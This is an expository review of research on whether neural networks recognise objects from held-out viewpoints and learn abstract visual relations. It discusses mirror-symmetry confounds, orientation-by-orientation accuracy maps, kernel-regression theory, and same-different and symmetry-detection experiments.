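Half the difference between the two points' horizontal positions is *a* cos θ, and half the sum is *c* sin θ. One picture therefore gives the width *a* and depth *c* of every pair of points, apart from two scale factors that are the same for all pairs. At any other angle φ, the first point appears at *a* cos φ + *c* sin φ, which is a weighted sum of the half-difference and half-sum from the first picture. The weights are the same for every pair, so if no choice of weights fits a new picture, it shows a different object. A perfectly frontal view doesn't give the depths, because sin θ is zero there.

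The proof assumes parallel projection, that every point is visible, and that each point has already been matched with its symmetric counterpart. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, point out that when the points have labels, creating a virtual view means swapping the left and right labels as well as reflecting the image, so the point that was the left ear becomes the right ear. A network that receives only pixels has no labels to swap, so its virtual view is just the reflected image.

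A network could therefore identify a mirror view correctly by working out the object's depth or by recognising a reflected picture. Recognising a reflection requires no information about depth, and the network does not even have to detect that the object is symmetric. Mirror symmetry is a confound in a test of three-dimensional understanding because either method could produce a high score on mirror views.

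Vetter and colleagues predicted that people would need fewer views to recognise symmetric objects. They tested this with computer-generated shapes resembling bent wire. Fourteen people saw one view of a shape and then had to pick out new views of it, rotated by up to 90°, from an equal number of similar shapes. They were right 77% of the time for symmetric shapes and 64% for asymmetric ones, where guessing would give 50%.

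Accuracy fell as the shape turned away from the training view and then rose again around the virtual view. When the experimenters chose a different training view, the virtual view moved from 90° to 54° away, and the peak moved with it. If symmetric shapes were simply easier to remember, that would have raised accuracy without producing a peak that moved with the virtual view.

They proposed that the brain stores a set of views and recognises a new one by how close it is to them. Symmetry would add virtual views to this set. They also suggested an alternative, which they thought perhaps more likely, that some neurons respond to features a view shares with its reflection. Neurons tuned to the training view would then respond to the virtual view too, so the brain would not need to construct or store anything extra.

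Monkeys can appear to recognize an object from the side opposite the one they learned when the two views look like mirror images. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994), in *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, showed three monkeys an unfamiliar object from one direction and tested them on rotated views mixed with other objects. Recognition usually declined as the object turned. But for some wire objects, recognition fell beyond about 30° and then recovered as the rotation approached 180°. This recovery occurred only for objects whose front and back views happened to look like mirror images, because the wire blocked little of the view of its other parts. It did not occur for opaque, amoeba-like objects.

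A test that used only the training view and the view from behind would have made it seem that the monkeys could recognise those wire objects from any direction. The opaque objects' outlines should also have been roughly mirrored from behind, but the monkeys did not benefit, so sharing an outline does not guarantee that a viewer will use it.

### How networks come to respond alike to mirror views

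Neurons in one area of the macaque brain respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to the frontal view. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial networks and traced it to two steps (*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, 2024).

In the first step, the convolutional layers become *reflection-equivariant*, which means that flipping the image flips the map of responses and changes nothing else. If *f* is the map of responses to an image *x*, then

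*f*(flip(*x*)) = flip(*f*(*x*)).

For example, a layer might mark where a nose in profile appears, whichever way the nose points. The mark for a left profile is then the mirror image of the mark for a right profile. The second step is spatial pooling, in which a later layer combines responses from across the whole image, for instance by averaging them. An average ignores position, so it is the same for a map and its reflection. Writing *h* for the pooling step,

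*h*(*f*(flip(*x*))) = *h*(flip(*f*(*x*))) = *h*(*f*(*x*)).

The pooled responses no longer distinguish an image from its reflection, although they can still distinguish a profile from a frontal view.

The architecture of a convolutional network does not guarantee equivariance to reflection. A filter that detects edges slanting to the right will not respond to edges slanting to the left, so training has to produce mirror-image filters. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, equivariance to left-right flips rose from layer to layer and was stronger than equivariance to upside-down flips or quarter turns.

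They then rendered 225 objects from nine directions, from left profile to right profile. For each layer, they tabulated how much the responses differed between every pair of views and correlated this table with its mirror image. The resulting index is high when a layer distinguishes views but responds similarly to mirrored ones. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first layer that pooled across the image. Replacing that layer with a plain average gave very similar values, so the effect did not depend on the weights the layer had learned.

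To find out what in the training caused this, they trained one small convolutional design on four sets of images and tested each network on the rendered objects:

| Training images | How training treats reflections | Mirror-symmetric responses to faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | No flipped copies, but all ten categories are symmetric | Considerable |
| House-number digits | No flipped copies, and most digits are asymmetric | Very low |
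| The same digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 still counts as a 7 | Considerable |
| The same digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 belongs to a separate class | Low |

The third network in effect had flip augmentation. It was trained only on digits, but it responded similarly to mirrored views of faces. Flipping one kind of image during training can therefore affect how a network treats mirror views of objects it has never seen. The first network had no flip augmentation at all, so testers cannot make mirror views new to a network just by leaving flips out of its training. The comparison between the first two networks is more confounded than the one between the last two, because the first two differed in both training procedure and images, while the last two differed only in the labels and the number of classes.

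These experiments measured internal responses, not accuracy on held-out views of objects seen from other angles in training. The effect also appeared in newer convolutional networks but not in a vision transformer, so the explanation may not apply to many current models. The transformer may still respond alike to mirror views, because the index is also near zero for a network that responds alike to every view.

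eLife published the reviewers' objections along with the paper. The first version relied on two older types of network and made no comparison with brain recordings, so Farzmahdi and colleagues added five more models and reanalysed recordings from macaques. One reviewer noted that the new index made the results hard to compare with earlier work. Another pointed to evidence that networks contain mirror-tuned units before any training. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that under a stricter criterion training more than doubled the number of such units in the first pooling layer. They also agreed with a reviewer that nobody had shown a network needs mirror-symmetric responses to recognise objects from all directions.

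The left and right profiles of a face have the same size, average brightness and contrast, while a frontal view may differ in all of them. A unit that measured only brightness could therefore appear to have learned about mirrored faces. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised average brightness and contrast across their images to prevent this, but Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025) later reported in a conference poster, *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, that the images still contain such confounds. They argue that equalising images does not remove them, because the features that pretrained networks rely on tend to lie near the centre of the picture. Two pictures can match on average but differ in the part that matters most to the network. Ramirez and colleagues recommend deliberately varying such properties and comparing how well rival explanations predict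 the responses to new data.

The last two digit networks are the best evidence against this objection. Both were tested on the same rendered objects, so the brightness of those pictures cannot by itself explain why one network had much stronger mirror-symmetric responses than the other. Simple image properties could still account for part of the effect in either network. For cars and boats, which look roughly alike from front and back, the index was high from the first layer even without training. Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest that low-level features may be responsible.

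The dispute matters much more for claims about what networks have learned than for the design of a held-out test. A mirror view has the same brightness and size as the training view it matches, and its local features are reflections of those in that view. Any of these similarities could help a network answer correctly even if it has not learned the object's three-dimensional shape.

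## Experiments with held-out views of objects

Average accuracy over held-out views does not show which of these similarities a network used, so Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each orientation.

### Accuracy mapped by orientation

The experiments used computer-rendered images of 50 aeroplanes, 50 cars and 50 Shepard-Metzler objects, which are bent figures made of cubes. In most experiments, all the objects came from one category and the network had to identify the individual object, such as a particular airliner among the 50 aeroplanes. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

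Between 10 and 40 of the 50 objects were *fully seen*, meaning the training images showed them in every orientation, and the rest were partially seen. Each object contributed 4,000 of the 200,000 images, so increasing the number of fully seen objects made the training set more varied but not larger.

During training, a partially seen object turned freely about one axis but only slightly about the other two. In one condition, the limits on those two axes were about 6° and 14° either side of a central position. If all possible orientations are plotted in a cube, with one rotation angle along each edge, this training range takes up about half of one per cent of the cube. The out-of-distribution test used these partially seen objects in all the other orientations.

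Cooper and colleagues tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and repeated each experiment five times with a new random choice of fully seen objects. The networks reached 100% accuracy on new images from the training orientations, so an i.i.d. test would have revealed no weakness.

To map accuracy on the unseen orientations, they divided the cube into small cells, computed the accuracy in each, and averaged over one of the three angles to get a two-dimensional map. For one training range, the cells with high accuracy formed a figure 8 around two holes where accuracy was low. Some of the high-accuracy cells were only a small turn away from the training range. Most of the others contained views that look like a training picture rotated within its own plane, like a photograph turned on a table. Average accuracy over all unseen orientations rose with the number of fully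 seen objects, but the map shows that the rise came mainly from these in-plane rotations, while accuracy in the holes stayed low.

### Predicting where networks succeed

Cooper and colleagues then tried to predict the map from geometry alone. Any two orientations of an object differ by a single turn through some angle φ about some axis **e**. For each test orientation, their model looks for the training orientation that gives the highest value of each of two quantities. One measures how small the turn is:

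*A* = max (1 − φ / 180°).

A view 45° from the nearest training orientation has *A* = 0.75. The other quantity measures how closely the axis of the turn lines up with the camera's line of sight **c**:

*E* = max |**c** · **e**|.

This is 1 if a training view can be turned into the test view by a rotation of any size about the line of sight, and 0 if every possible axis is perpendicular to that line. An object can have the same outline from behind as from in front, or from below as from above, so the model also calculates *A* and *E* after giving each training orientation a half turn. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters rescales each of the four values, and the sum of the rescaled values is the predicted accuracy, up to an overall shift and scale.

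With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition. Two deliberately uninformative models, one of them random, did very poorly. However, Cooper and colleagues chose the twelve parameters to make this correlation as high as possible, so it measures how well the three kinds of similarity can describe a map, which is easier than predicting a new one. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves 36% of the variation between orientations unexplained. Because correlation ignores overall level, a network whose accuracy ranged from 5% to 15% could give as high a correlation as one whose accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%.

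The separate parts of the model are more informative than the total. As the number of fully seen objects rose, in-plane rotation alone predicted the map better and small rotations alone predicted it worse. Cooper and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by randomly rotating all the training images within the plane. Accuracy became high in the orientations where networks had already done fairly well, but stayed at or below chance in the rest. The networks could evidently use in-plane rotations, but this did not help them with other rotations.

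The outline term mattered in one case, where some networks saw the partially seen planes only from the front during training but still recognised them from behind. A symmetric aeroplane has the same outline in both views. The term added little to the model's overall fit, probably because it explains so few views. A second patch of orientations as large as the training range would also cover only half of one per cent of the cube. Even perfect accuracy there would raise the average by about half a percentage point, which a tester who looked only at the average would miss.

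Aeroplanes and cars are nearly mirror-symmetric, so networks could succeed on them partly because some held-out views mirror views seen in training. Cooper and colleagues mention flips along an object's axes of symmetry among the changes of view that networks handled well, but their model has no separate term for mirror views. The Shepard-Metzler objects serve as the control because they are highly asymmetric, so the reflection of one view is generally not another view of the same object. The maps for these objects still divided into successful and unsuccessful regions, and accuracy still rose with the number of fully seen objects, so symmetry can't explain the whole effect. However, small rotations predicted accuracy better than in-plane rotations did for these objects. The control also doesn't remove mirrored outlines, since under parallel projection even an asymmetric object's outline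 from behind mirrors its outline from the front.

Cooper and colleagues also mixed the categories, using aeroplanes as the fully seen objects and Shepard-Metzler objects as the partially seen ones, or the reverse. Increasing the number of fully seen objects still helped. With 10 partially seen objects, however, chance accuracy in this version is 10%, because a network that can tell an aeroplane from a Shepard-Metzler object can narrow the answer to those ten.

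### Shortcut or limited generalisation

Cooper and colleagues describe their result as generalisation, which is fair for in-plane rotation. Rotating a picture in its plane never changes which object it shows, so a network that ignores such rotations has learned a rule that, unlike a shortcut, keeps working on new images. But the rule requires no knowledge of depth, so the result is weak evidence that a network has learned an object's three-dimensional shape.

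Matching outlines is closer to a shortcut, because two objects can have the same outline but differ inside it. Treating every picture and its reflection as the same object is also closer to a shortcut, because it works for a collection of cars but fails if the collection contains both an asymmetric object and its mirror image. The same held-out score could therefore reflect a sound rule in one collection and a shortcut in another.

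The partially seen design also contains a misleading cue. Outside the narrow range of orientations in which partially seen objects were shown, every training image showed a fully seen object. A network that learned this pattern would label unfamiliar views of partially seen objects as fully seen ones. The cue gives the wrong answer for every test image, which makes this an extreme reversed test. It could explain why accuracy in some orientations fell below chance, since a network that had learned nothing should be at chance.

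If so, the dark regions of the map understate what the networks learned. A network could represent an object's shape well enough to recognise it and still reject the right label because of the orientation. Testers could check this by scoring only the network's choice among the partially seen objects, since orientation doesn't help distinguish them.

Cooper and colleagues explain the successes differently, through shared features. A unit near the end of the network might respond to a certain shape of wing. Training on fully seen planes makes it respond to that wing from many directions, and a partially seen plane with a similar wing then benefits. To test this idea, they compared each strongly active unit's average response *a* in the training range with its average response *b* in another set of orientations:

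score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*).

The score is 1 if the two responses are equal. A unit whose response averaged 0.8 in one set and 0.6 in the other would score 0.86. Scores were higher in the orientations where networks succeeded, and the scores for fully and partially seen objects rose and fell together across experiments. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because views that look alike would produce similar responses in many networks, whether or not anything had spread from one object to another.

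### How wide the gap is

In-plane rotation is not always easy for networks. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2025) tests this with MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The experiment uses copies of every digit at *N* equally spaced angles and holds out all upright copies of one class, such as 5, for the out-of-distribution test. The remaining images are split at random, with 90% for training and 10% for an i.i.d. test.

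With eight angles, accuracy on the i.i.d. test closely followed training accuracy. Accuracy on the missing pose was far lower for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The networks had seen nine digits in all eight poses and the remaining digit in seven. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help.

Because the random split applied to the rotated copies, almost every i.i.d. test image had other copies of the same handwritten digit in training, as did the images in the missing pose. Neither test therefore measured performance on new handwriting, and the difference between their scores comes from the pose. But an inability to extend rotation to a new class may not be the only cause. No upright training image was a 5, so pose again worked as a cue against the right answer. Also, an upside-down 9 looks much like an upright 6, so when the upright 6s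 were missing, the training set still contained lookalikes labeled 9. Perin and Deny averaged over all ten choices of missing class, and this resemblance affects at least two of them.

Accuracy on the missing pose rose steadily with the number of angles, and became high once the angles were close together. With eight angles, the nearest training poses are 45° away. With 36, they would be 10° away, and a network could succeed by treating the missing picture as similar to its neighbours. More angles also meant more training images in this experiment, so the improvement alone does not show that spacing is the cause, though Perin and Deny's theory gives a reason to think it is.

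The theory rests on the mathematical result that a trained network behaves more and more like *kernel regression* as its layers become wider without limit. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image from the labels of the training images and a fixed measure of similarity between images, called the kernel. The network's design determines the kernel, and in this limit training does not change it.

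Take one example of each of two digits, with the labels +1 and −1, and show each at *N* angles. Arrange the 2*N* pictures in a ring so that the two digits alternate, and suppose that the similarity between two pictures depends only on how far apart they are in the ring. Let *K* be the table of all these similarities and *y* the list of labels. If the method has to predict picture *i* from all the others, a standard formula gives the size of its error:

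error = |(*K*⁻¹*y*)ᵢ| / (*K*⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

A table of similarities on a ring splits into waves of different frequencies, each with a strength λ. The labels run +1, −1, +1, −1 around the ring, which is exactly the wave with the highest frequency. Calling the strength of that wave λ_N, the formula becomes

error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all the waves).

The prediction falls on the correct side of zero whenever this error is below 1.

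The smallest possible ring, with two views of each digit, shows how this works. In the invented numbers below, each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Similarity to the other view of the same digit | Similarity to each view of the other digit | Error | Prediction for a missing picture with label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 (correct side) |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.02 | −2.02 (wrong side) |

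In the second row, the digit looks more like the other digit than like its own rotated copy, and the prediction is badly wrong. This can easily happen with pixels. Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

The error falls if the digits are less alike, because λ_N rises and the numerator shrinks. It also falls if the views are closer together, because more of the waves become very weak and the average of 1/λ grows. Both effects depend on local similarity between pictures. The calculation does not detect that one rotation connects all the views of a digit, or transfer that fact from one digit to another.

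The distance from a held-out view to the nearest training view can determine the score. Suppose testers photograph an object every 5° and hold out a random tenth of the pictures. About 99% of the held-out views will have at least one training picture only 5° away. If the testers hold out a continuous 90° range instead, the view in the middle is 45° from the nearest training picture. Both tests use new images of the same object, but only the second gives much evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar views. Its average accuracy will still mix easy views near the edges of the gap with hard ones in the middle, so accuracy is best reported as a function of distance from the training range.

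The theory is approximate for real images. Two handwritten digits do not form a perfect ring, so Perin and Deny averaged their similarities to make the formula apply. The formula then tracked the error of kernel regression well for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks that keep position information to the end. It did worse for convolutional networks that average over the whole image in their last layer. Those networks made remarkably small errors on rotated digits, and Perin and Deny tentatively suggest that they pick up local structure that rotated copies share. This exception matters because many common networks, including the ResNets that Cooper and colleagues used, also average in this way.

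The theory also does not cover networks whose measure of similarity changes as they learn. Ordinary finite networks behaved much as the theory predicted on rotated digits, but Perin and Deny do not rule out that other networks, or networks trained on other datasets or with other settings, could really learn a symmetry.

### Wire shapes and chairs

Madan and colleagues (2022) tested convolutional networks on new combinations of category and viewpoint. In such a test, the networks may have seen every category and every viewpoint in training, but not the combinations being tested. Perin and Deny list this among several earlier studies that found a substantial drop in performance.

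*Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel, 2023) tests three rules that a network might use to recognise objects from new views. If the network reconstructs an object's full three-dimensional shape, it should recognise the object after any rotation. If it just matches flat pictures, it should succeed only near the training views. If it combines several training views by weighted sums, as in Poggio and Vetter's proof, it should succeed at every angle around the axis on which the object turned in training.

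The experiment used 10,000 computer-generated wire shapes resembling bent paperclips, whose parts rarely hide one another. Each network learned to identify individual shapes from one to twelve evenly spaced views of each, taken as the shape turned about the vertical axis. The test used rotations about all three axes.

With one or two training views, accuracy was high only near those views, as flat matching would predict. With three or more, networks did better between the training views than matching each view separately could explain. After training at −15° and 15°, accuracy was higher at 0° than at 30°, although both are 15° from the nearest training view. At the same distance from the nearest training view, then, a view between training views is easier than one beyond them.

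Networks trained on views from −30° to 30° succeeded within that range but failed outside it, even with as many as 21 training views. They did no better on rotations about a new axis, even after training on twelve views spread over a full circle. None of the three rules fits all these results. Siddiqui and colleagues consider weighted sums the closest, but such sums should have worked well beyond the training range for wire shapes, because little of the wire is ever hidden.

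Accuracy also improved with the number of shapes in training. When each shape appeared at −60°, 0° and 60°, going from 10 to 10,000 shapes raised accuracy most clearly between 100° and 260°, a range with no training views. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that networks share knowledge between objects, which agrees with Cooper and colleagues. However, adding shapes also increased the number of training images.

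Siddiqui and colleagues used flip augmentation as part of a standard training recipe, which makes the results in that range harder to interpret. From far away, the back view of a thin wire is almost the mirror image of its front view. Logothetis and colleagues found this effect in monkeys. Mirrored copies of views at −60°, 0° and 60° therefore resemble views at 120°, 180° and 240°, all within the range that improved. The match is imperfect because the camera was close to the objects, so perspective would have distorted it. Even so, success near 180° is poor evidence that a network can handle views unlike any in its training.

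Siddiqui and colleagues also tested chairs, which they tilted at random before rendering to break their symmetry. A tilted chair is still symmetric, but once its plane of symmetry no longer contains the axis of rotation, the reflection of a view usually belongs to an orientation that the rotation never reaches. The chairs gave similar results to the wire shapes, so the failure on new axes was not specific to wires.

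Siddiqui and colleagues describe in-plane rotations as particularly hard for networks, whereas Cooper and colleagues found that networks succeeded mainly on these rotations. Differences in the training sets probably explain this apparent conflict. Cooper and colleagues showed networks up to 40 objects from every orientation, including every in-plane rotation. Siddiqui and colleagues turned all their training objects about a single vertical axis, so their networks had no examples of in-plane rotation. When they added random in-plane rotations to the training pictures, accuracy on those rotations improved, but accuracy on turns about the remaining axis did not. Cooper and colleagues saw the same limit when they made that change.

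### Holding out objects as well as views

A network that recognises a familiar object from a new direction might still fail on an object it has never seen, so testing each ability needs a different split of the data. Researchers hold out views by training the network on some views of each object and testing it on others. When they hold out objects instead, they keep every picture of certain objects out of training. The network can't have learned names for those objects, so researchers usually ask it whether two pictures show the same object.

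Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, split their data by object. Of 288 Shepard-Metzler objects, all made of ten cubes with three bends, they used 200 for training, 30 for validation and 58 for testing. Each trial paired a picture of an object with a picture of either the same object or its mirror image, seen from the same angle or from one up to 180° away.

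As a baseline, Khazoum and colleagues trained networks that pass both pictures through the same encoder and then compare the results. These networks were nearly perfect on the training objects but at chance, about 50%, on new ones, except when the rotation was within the picture plane. If they had tested only the training objects, Khazoum and colleagues might have concluded that the networks had learned to rotate shapes in depth.

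They then built a model that did succeed on the test objects, with 96.13% accuracy. One part converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid of responses that the model can turn, and another describes the chain of cubes as a series of directions such as up, left or back. A third part compares two such descriptions and either gives an answer or turns one object and tries again. People who did the task without being able to turn the objects scored 91.14%.

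The gap between 96% and chance does not measure the benefit of the design alone, because the successful model was explicitly trained on how the cubes fit together, while the baseline networks had to learn from pairs of pictures and the answers. Turning the objects was not necessary for success, since a version that compared the descriptions directly scored 97.03%. The new objects also came from the same narrow family as the training objects, so the result may not extend to shapes with a different structure.

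*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* tested large pretrained networks on a similar task, including three DINOv3 models, which learned from 1.7 billion unlabeled images. It kept the networks fixed and trained a small classifier on their responses to 20,000 pairs of pictures for each version of the task. Accuracy fell as the difference in orientation grew. In the hardest version, with block figures in unrestricted poses, only the largest of the DINOv3 models showed any ability, and only around its 18th layer.

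The study divided the pairs into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the others. It describes balancing the parts by answer but does not mention keeping all pairs of one object together. The figures contained only five to nine cubes, so the same figure probably appeared in several parts. A good score on this test shows that a network's responses contain enough information to tell an object from its mirror twin, but may not show that the classifier could do so for a new object. In the versions with words instead of figures, the classifier could also judge whether each word was mirrored, without comparing the two pictures. The study included strings in an invented alphabet, but a classifier could also learn which way those symbols face if it saw them often enough.

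The supervised transformer was trained with flip augmentation, which teaches a network to treat a picture and its reflection alike, and it did poorly on this task. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also trained with flips and did much better, so flips can't be the only reason. On the easiest block figures, most of the networks lost the relevant information towards their final layers, though DINOv3 kept it. A test that used only the final output would not have shown an ability that most of the networks had in earlier layers.

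In *MOO*, Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 artificial cows and rendered each from 128 directions, at 16 angles around the animal and 8 heights. The cows all have the same body and pose and differ only in the brown and white pattern of their coats, so a network cannot identify a cow by its outline. The training set contains 500 of the cows and the test set contains the other 500. In the test, a network has to match different pictures of the same cow. Grolleau and colleagues also shifted each camera position at random by up to 10° sideways and 5° vertically, so that a network could not use the regular grid of viewpoints as a shortcut.

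The cows' coats are asymmetric, so the left flank gives no information about the right. Mirroring a picture of the left side produces a right-side view with a coat that belongs to no cow in the collection, so mirrored views don't help a model recognise an individual cow, as they would a symmetric car. The asymmetry can also make a held-out view impossible to match. If one picture shows only the left flank and another only the right, a model can't tell whether they show the same cow, however well it understands three-dimensional shape. Testers need to separate low scores on such pairs, which reflect missing information, from failures to use information that both pictures contain.

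Grolleau and colleagues found that matching pictures of the same cow was harder when the camera was less than 30° above the horizontal, where two pictures may have little of the coat in common. Side views gave better results than front or rear views, which show less of the coat pattern. Networks trained on high camera positions also did better on low ones than networks trained on low positions did on high ones. A camera above the animal can capture its back and part of both flanks, whereas a camera beside it captures mostly one flank, so the difficulty of a given gap in viewpoint can depend greatly on which side of the gap the training images come from.

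## Experiments with abstract visual tasks

Even a computer-generated cow has properties that affect the score but aren't part of the question, such as how much of its coat a low camera can see. Abstract tasks reduce this problem. They ask about a relation between parts of an image, such as whether a pattern is symmetric, whether two shapes are the same or whether a line forms a closed loop. A program draws every image, so the experimenter can decide which other properties vary with the answer, but can still overlook a cue. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues reviewed such tasks in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (2021) and found shortcomings in the datasets then in use.

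### Mirror-symmetric patterns

*Symmetry perception by deep networks* (Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) tests whether networks can detect mirror symmetry, which was a confound in the tests of held-out views. The images are grids of random grey levels, 20 columns wide. In half of them the right side mirrors the left, and in the rest the two sides are unrelated noise. A plain grey band of varying width covers the middle columns.

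The training images had either no band or a band four columns wide. The out-of-distribution test used bands of 2, 6, 14, 16 and 18 columns, as well as darker images with a four-column band. When the band is *b* columns wide, the closest pair of matching columns is *b* + 1 columns apart. This distance is one or five columns in the training images, but 15 to 19 in the test images with the three widest bands. A network could therefore pass an i.i.d. test by comparing only columns near the middle.

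Most of the networks were *feed-forward*, meaning information passes through their layers once. They had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and Sundaram and colleagues then trained them on 4,000 of the noise images. Three of them were almost perfect on new images with the training bands and also handled bands of two and six columns. Accuracy fell by 20 to 50% when the band was 14 columns or wider.

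A *recurrent* network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, was almost perfect at every band width. It took fewer than 30 steps when the informative columns were close to the middle, but 50 when they were eight columns away. This suggests that it compares the two sides from the centre outwards.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that recurrent connections probably matter for perceiving symmetry. Their comparison doesn't isolate recurrence, because the successful network also trained from scratch on 100,000 small images, 25 times as many as the object-recognition networks had. The fairest comparison is with a feed-forward network that trained on the same images and had widely spaced filters to help it compare distant columns. It still got worse as the band widened. But one of the pretrained object-recognition networks was also recurrent and did no better than the feed-forward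 ones, so recurrence alone isn't enough.

They also examined which images each network represented as similar, and compared this with what they would expect from a network that tracked a single property. The feed-forward network DenseNet matched a detector that works only for narrow bands (a correlation of 0.54) better than either of two versions of a general symmetry detector (0.25 and 0.39). The successful recurrent network matched the general detectors at 0.81 and 0.85. For two other networks, the best match was whether a band was present, so Sundaram and colleagues said that the networks relied on the band. That conclusion is too strong, because half the images at each band width are symmetric, so the band gives no information about the answer, and a network can represent a property without using it to decide. Comparing only the columns near the middle is a more plausible shortcut.

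Ten people learned the task from eight examples, without anyone mentioning symmetry, and then classified 50 new images almost perfectly. However, all of those images had the four-column band, so the experiment did not measure how well people classify images with the wide bands that the networks failed on.

### Same or different

Much of the research on same-different judgements uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems. In the first problem, each image shows two random outlines, and the answer is "same" if they are identical apart from their position. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) argued that convolutional networks solve such problems by rote memorisation. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later reported high accuracy on all 23 problems with a larger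 network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and given 28,000 training examples.

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, considered success of this kind inconclusive because the same program had drawn the training and test images. They trained the same type of network on the original outlines and tested it on nine new kinds of shape. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the network gives a random "same" image a higher score than a random "different" one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on where the cutoff between "same" and "different" is set.

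| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| New images of the original outlines | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open polygons | 0.8 or higher |
| Polygons drawn with a two-pixel line instead of one, scrambled shapes | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Randomly coloured outlines, filled shapes, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

The relation is the same in every row, so a network that had learned it should have done well in all of them. The networks did better when trained on nine of the ten kinds of shape and tested on the tenth, but they still did poorly on the bent lines. Puebla and Bowers also trained networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four more. The AUC was acceptable for rectangles but poor for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. On the last three, the networks tended to classify different shapes as the same.

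Reflection may explain some of these errors. Under the recipe for the bent lines, the two shapes in a "different" pair are left-right mirror images. The same is true of the connected squares, and the connected circles are the same shape turned upside down. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that convolutional networks that pool across the whole image respond similarly to an object and its reflection. The ResNets in this experiment pool in that way, so they may have failed to detect the difference between the two shapes, which is a narrower problem than lacking the concept of "different". Reflection can't explain all the errors, because the networks also did poorly on straight lines that differed only in length. Testers could find out how much it explains by using "different" pairs that are not reflections.

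Puebla and Bowers concluded that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn same-different relations. Writing in Nautilus, Funke agreed that the networks were not generalising the concept, but urged great caution in claiming that such networks cannot learn it. The experiments also do not show which cue the networks used instead of the relation. A network that scores poorly on coloured outlines could be using a shortcut, or it could be comparing shapes properly but unable to process colours it has never seen in this task.

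Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found much better generalisation with a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer. They trained it further on one of four kinds of object: random outlines called squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects on a white background. No individual object appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the median percentage accuracy over five training runs.

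| Further training on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Each of the four versions of the network scored at least 99.4% on new objects of the kind it had trained on, so those scores are almost useless for predicting how it would do on other kinds. The version trained on coloured shapes performed at chance on squiggles, while the version trained on squiggles did well on every kind of object.

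The training images explain much of this. In the set of coloured shapes, two different objects always differ in colour, texture and shape, so a network can answer by comparing colour alone. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with pairs in which the three properties disagreed. A transformer trained from scratch on the coloured shapes answered "same" for 86% of pairs that matched only in colour, and for 15% of those that matched only in shape. It still scored 91% on the ordinary test. CLIP pretraining weakened this preference but did not remove it. The pretrained network answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape, compared with 2% when the training shapes were plain grey silhouettes. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, which is probably why they were the best training images.

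The result shows that a standard network can generalise this relation widely, but it doesn't overturn everything Puebla and Bowers found. Even with CLIP pretraining, the convolutional network averaged only 83.9% on the other three kinds of object after training on squiggles, compared with 97.8% for the transformer. One of the transformer's five training runs also did substantially worse than the rest, which a median doesn't show. And "different" objects in these four sets are seldom reflections of each other, so the tests largely avoid the comparison that may have made the earlier networks fail.

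A more recent study changed the training procedure instead of the network. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks, without pretraining, on the original outlines and Puebla and Bowers' nine kinds of shape. Ordinary training looks for one set of parameters φ that minimises the total loss over all the kinds of shape *t*:

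Σ *L*ₜ(φ).

Gupta and colleagues used a form of *meta-learning*, which looks for a good starting point θ instead. The network takes a training step of size α on a few examples of one kind of shape, and the procedure judges θ by the loss after that step:

Σ *L*ₜ(θ − α∇*L*ₜ(θ)).

Starting parameters do well only if a small adjustment works for every kind of shape, which should favour parameters that capture what the kinds have in common.

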